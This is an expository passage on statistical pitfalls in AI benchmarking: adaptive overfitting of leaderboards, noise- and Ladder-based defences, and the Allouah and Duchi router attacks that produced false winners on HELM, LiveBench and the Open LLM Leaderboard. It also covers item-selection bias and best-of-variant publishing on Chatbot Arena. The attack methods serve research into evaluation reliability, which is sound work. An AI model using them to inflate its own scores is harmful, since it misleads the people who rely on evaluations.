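The attacker never has to read a question. On 500 items, a random sheet gets 250 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. The sheets that the attacker keeps get about 259 right, so each agrees with the hidden answers on nearly 52% of the items. A majority vote amplifies this slight advantage, much as a large jury can be more reliable than any of its members. With 50 random sheets, the final sheet scores about 57%. With 500, it scores about 71%. Its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. (Smith gives slightly lower scores for the same ratios of sheets to items, 55% and 67%.)

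Each sheet's advantage is of order 1/√n, and the vote multiplies it by roughly √k, so the attack overstates the pass rate by order √(k/n). This matches the upper limit except for a logarithmic factor and constants, which can matter in practice. With 1,000 sheets and 50,000 items, the attack gains only about 3 points, while the upper limit is 33.

Rounding the scores gives little protection against the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works if the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle published scores to five decimal places. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 hidden answers, and the attacker didn't know which ones. The attacker's final answer sheet scored well above 50% on the leaderboard but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 answers.

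An attacker who knows which items are in the test can do better still. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) states that such an attacker can recover the entire answer key of a yes/no test with n items from on the order of n / log n scores, which is fewer than the number of items when the test is large.

Feldman and colleagues also find that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed to overstate accuracy by a given amount rises at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, starting from a model that was about 75% accurate. Their best attack gained about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions. On a yes/no test of the same size, the coin-tossing attack would gain about 7.

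### Defending with noise

The simplest defence is to divide the n items into k groups and use a new group for each submission. Each score is then based on only n/k items, all of them fresh. Smith shows that the worst error is of order √(k log k / n), which is no better than publishing exact scores on the full set.

Adding random noise to each score works better. The theory behind it uses differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one item in the dataset changes the probability of every outcome only slightly. Formally, given parameters ε and δ, for any two datasets that differ in one item, the probability of an outcome under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ.

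A model overfits an item when its success on that item depends on the item having been in the test. Under differential privacy, the developer would probably have reached the same model if a fresh item had replaced it, so the model should do about equally well on both. This protection extends to a series of submissions because nothing the developer does with private answers makes them less private, and because k answers that each have parameter ε have a combined parameter of only about ε√k, even if the developer bases each question on earlier answers.

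A transfer theorem completes the argument by showing that answers that are both differentially private and close to the true scores on the hidden items are also close to the population values. Smith describes a simple method that adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n to each score. The worst error is then of the same order, instead of √(k/n), so the number of items needed for a fixed accuracy grows with √k instead of k.

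The drawback is that every developer receives noisy scores, including those who would never have overfitted. With 10,000 items and 100 submissions, the formula gives noise of about 3 points, which could hide most real improvements. The organiser also has to decide in advance how many submissions to allow.

*Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) describes a method that can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in n, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data points, which is usually enormous. Later work proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² arbitrary, adaptively chosen questions.

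One way around the limit is to answer most questions with a single bit. Thresholdout, the main algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns only a confirmation to the developer. Otherwise, it returns a noisy estimate of the population value. The number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as the developer overfits the training data no more than about n² times. Thresholdout therefore suits developers whose training scores usually predict performance on new data.

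The same work gives a second argument, which applies the Occam bound to the total length of the answers. The fewer bits the answers take, the less the developer can overfit. Neither approach includes the other, because a short answer may reveal a particular item, which differential privacy forbids, and a private answer may be very long. The work connects the two approaches through max-information, which measures the largest factor by which an outcome can change the probability of any dataset.

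### The Ladder

A leaderboard doesn't have to publish an accurate score for every submission. Visitors mainly want to know the best result so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, takes advantage of this:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as 5 points.
2. If a new submission beats the published best score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
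3. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

The proof counts the bits needed to reconstruct everything that a developer has seen. With a Ladder margin of 5 points, the best score can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, so it is enough to record when each rise happened and what the new score was. For 1,000 submissions, this takes about 360 bits, compared with 15,600 for exact scores. On 50,000 items, the Occam bound then gives an error margin of about 5 points. Adding the Ladder margin of 5 points puts the published best score within about 10 points of the best population pass rate so far.

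With a well-chosen margin, the worst error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The next table compares the formulas for 10,000 items. The formulas omit constant factors, so the figures show how the errors grow but are not guarantees.

| Method | 100 submissions | 10,000 submissions | 1,000,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance, exact scores | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 3.7 points |
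| Adaptive models, exact scores | 10 points | 100 points | over 100 points |
| Adaptive models, noisy scores | 3.2 points | 10 points | 32 points |
| Adaptive models, Ladder (best score only) | 11 points | 12 points | 13 points |

The Ladder's error barely grows with the number of submissions, k, but it shrinks slowly as the number of benchmark items, n, increases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes eight times as many items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the algorithm and improves the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many items. It also shows that any further improvement would bring progress on the general problem of adaptive estimation, where researchers had long been stuck. No method can reduce the error below order √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance.

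This protection prevents developers from learning about small improvements. Blum and Hardt reduce this problem with a version that sets the margin automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. The original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so this test mainly indicates that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is attacking. In a simulated majority-vote attack, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from choosing the best of k random sheets.

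The guarantee weakens if one participant opens many accounts and combines the feedback from them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error below ε with M accounts takes on the order of M/ε³ items, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so there is no need to assume that each participant has only one account.

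They also suggest that the Ladder could explain why heavily used benchmarks often remain reliable. If researchers respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best, they behave as if the organiser were running a Ladder, even when exact scores are available. Researchers have since tested a one-bit version with AI agents and have proposed other explanations, such as the similarity of competing models.

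### Several notions of best

The Ladder relies on a shared definition of "best", but language models are usually scored on several tasks, which users weight differently. One user may care mostly about coding and another about translation. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask what happens to the Ladder's protection when a leaderboard serves all these users.

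In their setup, an evaluator scores each submission on d criteria, using a fixed set of hidden items. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user requests a weighting of the criteria. The evaluator reports only the best weighted score achieved so far. Both the model and the weighting may depend on everything published earlier.

For a fixed accuracy and confidence, Allouah and Duchi determine how the number of items must grow with the number of submissions:

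- If d is fixed, the requirement grows in proportion to log k, as it does for models fixed in advance.
- Once d reaches the order of log k, the requirement grows in proportion to √k, as it does when the evaluator has to answer arbitrary adaptive questions.
- Between these cases, the cost of adaptivity grows exponentially with d.

Going from 10,000 submissions to 1,000,000 multiplies log k by 1.5 but √k by 10. However, the theorem doesn't give practical values for the constants, so an organiser can't use it to work out how many criteria are too many for a particular benchmark.

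The reason is a quantity they call frontier capacity. This is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each beats all its predecessors by at least a given margin, under some permitted weighting. Their example has two tasks and three models, which arrive in the order shown.

| Model | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Error with equal weights | Error with all weight on task 2 |
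|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 10 points. The third model has a lower average than the second, so an ordinary Ladder based on the average would publish nothing new. But for a user who cares only about task 2, the third model is a 30-point improvement. All three models therefore count towards the frontier capacity at a margin of 10 points.

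The capacity is small with a single score, because each successive model has to reduce the error by the full margin. A margin of 1/48, or about 2 points, allows at most 49 models. Allouah and Duchi construct a sequence of 4,096 models at that margin using 36 criteria, and prove that the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

A developer can use such a sequence to extract information about the hidden items by submitting each profile in turn with a small adjustment. The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer wants to measure on those items. The profile ensures that each submission is the best so far under its own weighting, so the published best score is that submission's own score. The developer therefore gets a new measurement in every round. In a simulation with 2,000 items and 4,096 submissions, this strategy caused an error more than four times as large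 as the error from an attack on a single fixed score.

Publishing only the winner's name doesn't solve the problem. The developer can submit the model of interest alongside one with a known population score, giving both a profile that no earlier submission can beat. The winner's name then shows which of the two is better, to within a small tolerance. The developer can repeat the comparison with new profiles and different known scores to find the unknown score by binary search. Seven comparisons narrow a range of 100 points to less than 1. The number of items required still grows with √k when there are enough criteria.

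Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users may rank models on only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to d, and the requirement reaches the √k scale only when d is of order k. But an organiser who publishes every model's score on every task can't enforce this restriction, because users can calculate any weighted average themselves.

Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, the Frontier Ladder, which keeps a new model's profile only if the model improves on the best result by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. Checking only the weighting the current user requested could discard a model that a later user needs. Suppose the leaderboard holds a model with no errors on task 1 and a 100% error rate on task 2, and a model with the opposite profile arrives while a user is asking about task 1. The new model is useless to that user but would be useful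 to a later user who asks about task 2.

The algorithm adds noise to both the comparisons and the profiles it keeps, and frontier capacity limits how many profiles it can keep. This gives the log k growth for a fixed number of criteria, d, but the number of items needed rises steeply with d. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2 − 2) items, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε at 10 points (0.1), this expression is about 32,000 for 5 criteria and 10 million for 10. When d is large, the organiser does better to ignore the geometry and add noise to each published best score, which takes on the order of √k items.

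### Attacks on language-model leaderboards

Random answer sheets are useless against tests with open-ended answers, since a random answer is almost never right. Allouah and Duchi get around this by combining two existing models. They attacked archived results from four benchmarks: HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, which apply standardised tests to language models; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models with downloadable weights. The attack has five steps:

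1. Set aside some items for calibration, and use them to pick two good models that tend to fail on different items.
2. Divide the remaining items at random into a reused set, which supplies the leaderboard scores, and a held-out set.
3. Create thousands of routers. A router is a rule that sends each prompt to one of the two models, here chosen at random.
4. Submit the routers to the leaderboard, and keep those that look good on the reused items.
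5. Build a final router that sends each prompt to the model favoured by a majority of the routers kept.

The archive already contained both models' results on every item, so scoring a router required no new model runs. The researchers compared two forms of feedback. With a single score, the attacker learned a router's average only if that average set a new record. With task profiles, the attacker learned a router's scores on all tasks, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. Each attack used 32,768 submissions, or 2,048 on LiveBench.

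They ran 250 trials per benchmark, each with a new random split of the items. A trial produced a false winner if the final router ranked first against the original models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best average and the best average on the held-out items. The table gives its 90th percentile.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, task profiles | False winners, single score | Score gap, task profiles | Score gap, single score |
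|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the routers built from task profiles each combined two strong models. Ranked against the 68 original models, they had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones, which is a respectable result but doesn't justify first place.

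Profile feedback reveals much more than single-score feedback. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the profiles of about 1,000 random routers per trial, but only about two single-score records. On HELM Lite, random routers set just two records in all 250 trials, so the single-score attacker received almost no feedback. The score gap there was still 2.0 points, which suggests that part of every gap in the table comes from sampling differences between the two sets of items.

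With task profiles, the attacker also needed to see the profiles of both underlying models. The false-winner rates in the table equal the share of trials in which the leaderboard had released both profiles, so the attack apparently failed only when one was missing.

Requiring a clear improvement reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% with task-profile feedback and 8.4% with single-score feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also withheld real improvements. With task-profile feedback, they eventually made the error of the published scores rise again on three of the benchmarks.

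These attacks were deliberate, and ordinary research doesn't involve submitting 32,768 random routers to a leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same kind of error. They argue that reassuring experience with single-score leaderboards doesn't answer this question, because developers are now guided by many task-level comparisons at once. Answering it would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models, then checking whether the improvements persist on fresh items.

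## How the choice of items changes what a score means

Benchmark makers often choose items based on models' results. They may include only questions that leading models fail, remove questions that look faulty, or keep a small subset whose results predict the full score. They usually have good reasons, but the choice can change what the score measures.

### Keeping the items that a model failed

Suppose a benchmark maker has 1,000 candidate items and runs a model once on each. The model passes half of the items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so its population pass rate is 50%. The maker wants a hard benchmark, so they keep only the items the model failed.

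| | Candidates | Failed and kept | Expected passes on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items (passed with probability 0.9) | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard items (passed with probability 0.1) | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| All items | 1,000 | 500 | 90 |

The model's score on the kept items is 0% at selection and about 18% on a rerun. Neither figure estimates 50%.

The rise from 0% to 18% is due to chance. The filter kept every item the model failed on its first attempt, including 50 that it usually passes, and the model's luck on a new attempt doesn't depend on its luck on the first. The other 32 points come from a distribution shift. Hard items were half of the candidates but are 90% of the benchmark, and rerunning the model doesn't change that proportion.

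The balance between chance and shift depends on how consistent the model is. If the model had a 50% chance of passing each item, the filter would select on luck alone, and the model would score 50% on the rerun. If it always passed half of the items and always failed the rest, it would score 0% on the rerun, and the whole difference would be distribution shift. Repeated testing makes the filter less dependent on luck but increases the shift. Keeping only the items that the model fails twice leaves about 5 easy items and 405 hard ones, and the model scores 11% on a third run.

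A maker who saves the rejected items can correct for the shift by rerunning the model on them. In the example, the model would pass about 82% of the 500 rejected items, and the average of 82% and 18% is 50%. Someone who has only the published benchmark can't make this correction.

### How the filter affects other models

Suppose the maker uses the finished benchmark to test a second model that was not used to select the items. Like the first model, it passes each item in one half of the candidates with probability 0.9 and each item in the other half with probability 0.1, but the halves may differ between the two models.

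| Second model's weaknesses | Population pass rate | Expected score on the kept items |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first model's | 50% | 18% |
| Unrelated to the first model's | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite to the first model's | 50% | 82% |

A model with opposite weaknesses is unlikely in practice, but the comparison is skewed even when the weaknesses aren't opposite. A weaker model with a population pass rate of 40% and weaknesses unrelated to the first model's would score 40% on the kept items, 22 points more than the first model scores on a rerun.

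*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined this problem using tests of whether one sentence follows from another. When two such datasets were filtered most strongly, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change their ranking. The filtered items could also be unfairly hard for a model built on the same pretrained model as the one used for filtering.

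*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can also remove whole skills from a benchmark if the filter model has already mastered them, even when the task requires them. A later model that lacked one of those skills would lose no marks for it.

More recent evidence suggests that different model families often have different weaknesses. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) compares models descended from Meta's Llama with models descended from Alibaba's Qwen. In five of six benchmarks, models from the two families with equal total scores performed very differently on more than a third of the items. On two of the benchmarks, choosing questions by features that predicted which family they favoured turned a near-tie into a lead of 6 to 11 points for either family.

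A benchmark maker can try to avoid this by choosing the items that behave most alike across model families. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* reports a test of this idea by Zheng and Yang. They chose items using the models of half the owners, then scored the other half's models on those items. The overall ranking changed little, but near-tied models from different families swapped places more often than on comparable random subsets.

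### What an information bound covers

Russo and Zou's theorem also applies to the choice of items. If the model's result on each item is treated as a separate score and one of the kept items is drawn at random, the average result of the draw is the score on the whole benchmark. The theorem then limits the average difference between the score at selection and the score on a rerun to √(I/2), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the draw and the model's results.

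If the maker chooses items by a rule unrelated to the model's chance successes and failures, I is zero, and the expected score is the same at selection and on a rerun. Such rules include choosing at random, by topic, or by expert ratings that don't depend on the model's results.

If the results alone determine which single item the maker picks, I reaches its maximum, the entropy of the choice. In the 1,000-item example, I is lower because the maker draws at random from the kept items. Before the run, the uncertainty about which item will be drawn is 6.54 nats. Once the results are known, about 500 items are equally likely, which leaves 6.21 nats. I is therefore 0.33 nats, which gives a bound of 40 points, compared with an actual difference of 18.

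A filter may use a statistic that is only indirectly related to the results. Russo and Zou show that the mutual information between that statistic and the results then limits the bias from selection. In their example, a researcher measures many biological markers, selects the one with the highest variance, and reports its average. If the measurements are normally distributed, the sample variance is independent of the sample average, so this selection causes no bias. This doesn't hold for repeated pass/fail results, because their variance depends only on the share of passes. A maker who drops items on which a model's attempts disagree is therefore selecting items by their scores.

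The bound doesn't cover distribution shift, because it compares the score at selection with the model's expected score on the kept items. In the example, that expected score is 18%, not 50%. If a model always passes half of the candidates and always fails the others, its results don't vary by chance, so the mutual information is zero. The bound then correctly implies that a rerun will give the same score of 0%.

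### Questions that leading models failed

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written academic questions. They wanted harder questions because leading models already scored over 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores that close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish between models.

Before contributors could submit a question, the organisers' system tested it on several leading models. All of the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check and went to human reviewers. A prize fund of $500,000 also gave contributors a reason to write questions that the models would fail.

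Phan and colleagues then ran the filter models and others on the finished benchmark. The table gives the results for questions without images.

| Model | Used as a filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
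| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the non-zero scores to random variation in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

We can't tell from these results how much the filter distorted the ranking. Grok 2 wasn't used in the filtering but did worse than three of the four filter models listed, which suggests that the models shared many weaknesses. o3-mini may have scored higher than o1 because it is more capable, or because o1 was used to filter the questions. Testing both on a sample of rejected questions would help to separate these explanations. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to detect overfitting, but if those questions passed through the same filter, they can't be used to detect a shift that the filter caused.

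This kind of filter also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of the candidate questions have wrong official answers, and the models fail all of these but only 10% of the sound questions. Questions with wrong official answers then make up 17% of those that pass the filter. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

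After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. They note that other expert-level benchmarks have similar rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

### Removing faulty items

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model's fix is graded by hidden tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these tests reject correct solutions. One requires the program to show a warning with exact wording, although the task description never mentions a warning.

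To find such items, OpenAI had 93 software developers rate 1,699 items, with three developers rating each one. It rejected an item if any of its three raters reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the items. OpenAI then selected 500 of the rest, including as many of the longest tasks as possible, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one because the population of tasks had changed. Selection on chance can't explain the increase, since the developers judged the tasks and tests rather than a model's results. Based on the two scores, GPT-4o would have passed roughly 8% of the rejected items, so not all of them were impossible. OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably too strict.

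Scores may have risen partly because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer over an hour, compared with 9% in the new set. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each difficulty level and found that they also rose. This supports its explanation that the filter removed infeasible items, although estimated working time is only a rough measure of difficulty. The new score better predicts performance on clearly described tasks with fair tests, but it could be too optimistic for a company whose bug reports are vague.

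In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified again, reviewing the 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers examined each item, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tests that reject correct solutions are more common among the items that models fail. If the other 362 items had no faults, the rate for the full set would be 16%. Even this is higher than the 5% to 10% estimated by the research group Epoch AI, which relied partly on the original screening by three developers per item. The two organisations may also have defined faults differently.

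An audit of failed items is also likely to miss tests that are too weak, because a weak test lets a model pass with an incomplete solution. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 items and fails all 82 faulty ones. Removing those 82 would raise its score from 80% to 96%, but any undeserved passes would remain. Rather than remove the faulty items, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

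It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while software engineers in a separate review put the number at 249.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some faulty tests accepted incomplete fixes and others rejected valid ones, so removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score.

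### Small subsets that predict the full score

Some evaluators select items to save money. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites an evaluation of one large model that took 4,200 GPU hours. A cheaper approach is to run a new model on a few items and use older models' results to predict its score on the rest.

A small set of selected questions can predict a model's full benchmark score well. *tinyBenchmarks* reports an average error of under 2 points when predicting full MMLU scores from 100 selected questions. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly, the raw score on 100 random ones would be off by about 4 points on average.

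Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. They gave the methods full results for some of the models, then had them predict each remaining model's score from only 50 items. When the models were split at random, nearly all the methods did better than simply averaging results on 50 random items. Much of the improvement didn't depend on careful selection. Choosing items at random and fitting a regression to the full results reduced the error by 37%, while choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets reduced it by 42%.

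They then used the weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest ones, which is closer to how developers evaluate a new release. Most methods no longer beat the average of a random sample, because their predictions depend on patterns in the weaker models' errors. For example, if weaker models that fail algebra questions also fail geometry questions, a few algebra questions can predict both results. A stronger model that has mastered only algebra would not fit this pattern. The average of a random sample doesn't rely on these patterns, so it remains unbiased for every model.

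One method consistently beat the random sample, even for stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every item, then uses the 50 observed results to correct the average prediction. The correction keeps the method reliable when the predictions are poor, but the gain is modest. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the actual results, the typical error falls by at most about 13%.

The loss of accuracy is not always large. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) withheld one whole family of models at a time and found that almost all methods became slightly less accurate. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses older models to choose which whole benchmarks to keep, and notes that newer models can differ from older ones as a group, which affects the predictions. The choice of benchmarks also limits which models can be assessed. With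 a cutoff of July 2024, 65 later models had results on the five benchmarks chosen by one method, but only 12 had results on the five chosen by another.

### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also keep the items fixed and select which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating rather than a pass rate. Singh and colleagues, some of whom had submitted models to the site, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Developers could publish the best result and withhold the others.

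The highest rating tends to be too high, as does the best of many benchmark scores. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the copies. The researchers also submitted two variants of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. Chance would produce that overlap, but chance is also enough to make the highest rating too high when only that rating is published. Each rating had a margin of about 21 points. With 27 equally good variants and margins that size, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

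LMArena estimates a smaller effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do reduce this bias. If a rating is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 votes would reduce the error to about 5 points, because the original votes would then be a quarter of the total. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

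The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few companies. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. It also defends the practice, arguing that early feedback helps developers find their best model.

If one variant is better at pleasing the site's voters, its advantage will persist as new votes come in, but it may not be the best variant for people with other needs. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many variants each developer can test. Readers could then see how many variants the developer had tried and how much their scores varied.

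## Claims that no finite test can certify without further assumptions

An evaluator can avoid every problem of reuse and selection and still know little about how well a model will do in use. Suppose a model passes 90% of a very large random sample of benchmark items, but 30% of its users' tasks are of a kind that the benchmark doesn't contain. The other 70% follow the benchmark's task population, so they contribute 0.7 × 90%, or 63 percentage points, to the pass rate in use. The missing kind can contribute anything from 0 to 30 points, so the pass rate in use is between 63% and 93%.

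Testing more items from the benchmark's population can't narrow this range, but testing a few tasks of the missing kind can. With 100 random such tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points at 95% confidence. Because these tasks make up only 30% of use, the overall pass rate is then uncertain by about 4 points in either direction.

### How far a shift can move the pass rate

The total variation distance between two task populations is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of tasks. It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no task in common. The tasks that a model passes form one such set, so its pass rates on the two populations can't differ by more than this distance. Adding the distance to the Occam bound gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

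|measured pass rate − pass rate in use| ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ) + total variation distance.

In the example, the distance between the populations is 0.3, or 30 points. If the developer used 10 bits to choose the model and the benchmark has 500 items, the total margin at 95% confidence is 40.3 points. Fixing the model in advance reduces it to 36.1 points, and also increasing the benchmark to 50,000 items reduces it to 30.6. Neither step reduces the 30 points due to the distance between the populations, because that distance is the same whichever items the evaluator draws. The number of bits limits only how far the choice of model could depend on those items.

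A model's pass rates on two populations of tasks can differ by at most the total variation distance between the populations. No smaller limit holds for every model, because the pass rates of a model that passes only the tasks more common in the first population differ by exactly that distance.

For a score of 90%, a distance of 0.3 allows any pass rate from 60% to 100%. The narrower range of 63% to 93% holds only if the familiar tasks keep their old proportions. A different shift of the same size could replace only tasks that the model passes, all with tasks that it fails, which would lower the pass rate to 60%.

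The distance can also greatly exaggerate the effect of a shift. If someone rewords every item, the old and new populations may have no items in common. The distance is then 1 and the limit is vacuous, even if the model does equally well on both versions. To conclude more, an evaluator has to assume some link between the two populations, for example that rewording makes no difference. Any theorem about performance on a new population, including the one for models trained by reinforcement learning, needs a link of this kind.

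### Testing for many environments at once

Some claims concern several populations at once, such as a vendor's claim that a model works well for every one of its customers. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a finite number of tests can support such a claim. They define a capability as a summary of how a model behaves across a family of tasks, where each task consists of a distribution over items and a rule for judging the answers. When the tasks represent different settings of use, they call them environments. The capability might be a list of the model's failure rates in every environment, or only the highest rate.

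An evaluation succeeds if, for every possible model, all its estimates are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator may choose each item based on earlier results but can't inspect the model's internals.

If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately. Wu and colleagues prove that m unrelated environments can require on the order of m/ε² tests:

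1. Each environment contains a single question. The model answers at random, and its failure rate is either 2ε above 50% or 2ε below.
2. A separate coin toss decides the direction for each environment, so results in one reveal nothing about another.
3. Estimating a failure rate to within ε requires finding out its direction. This takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, as it would for a slightly biased coin.
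4. The evaluator has to do this m times.

The same requirement applies if the evaluator wants only the worst failure rate, because any of the environments could be the worst.

Overlap between environments can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one customer's work is 90% coding and 10% translation, and another's is the reverse. The evaluator can test the model on one sample, half coding and half translation, and weight the results differently for each customer. For the first customer, each coding result counts 1.8 times (90% divided by 50%) and each translation result 0.2 times. If the model passes 80% of the coding items and 60% of the translation items, its estimated pass rate is 78% for the first customer and 62% for the second.

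Large weights make such estimates less stable because they give a few results too much influence. The chi-squared divergence measures this effect. If an item has probability p in the environment and q in the evaluator's sampling distribution, the divergence is the average of (p/q − 1)² over items drawn from the sampling distribution. It is 0.64 for each of the two customers.

The chi-squared radius of a family, written V, is the largest divergence for any of its environments when the evaluator chooses the sampling distribution that makes this largest value as small as possible. The radius is 0 if all the environments are identical, and m − 1 if no two of the m environments share an item. Wu and colleagues use it in the following protocol:

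1. Choose a sampling distribution that achieves the radius, or nearly does.
2. Draw n items from it and run the model on them.
3. For each environment, multiply each result by p/q. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate for that environment.
4. To limit the effect of a few very large weights, divide the weighted results into blocks, average each block, and use the median of those averages.

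The number of tests required is of order (1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε², which grows with the logarithm of the number of environments if V stays fixed. For example, suppose each environment is a different half of a common pool of tasks. If the evaluator samples evenly from the pool, every weight is either 2 or 0, so the divergence is always 1. The next table gives the number of tests that guarantee a margin of 5 points in all environments with 95% confidence. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is sufficient here because no weight exceeds 2.

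| Environments | Tests if sampled separately | Tests with one shared sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26,700 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 6,600 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 million | 8,500 |

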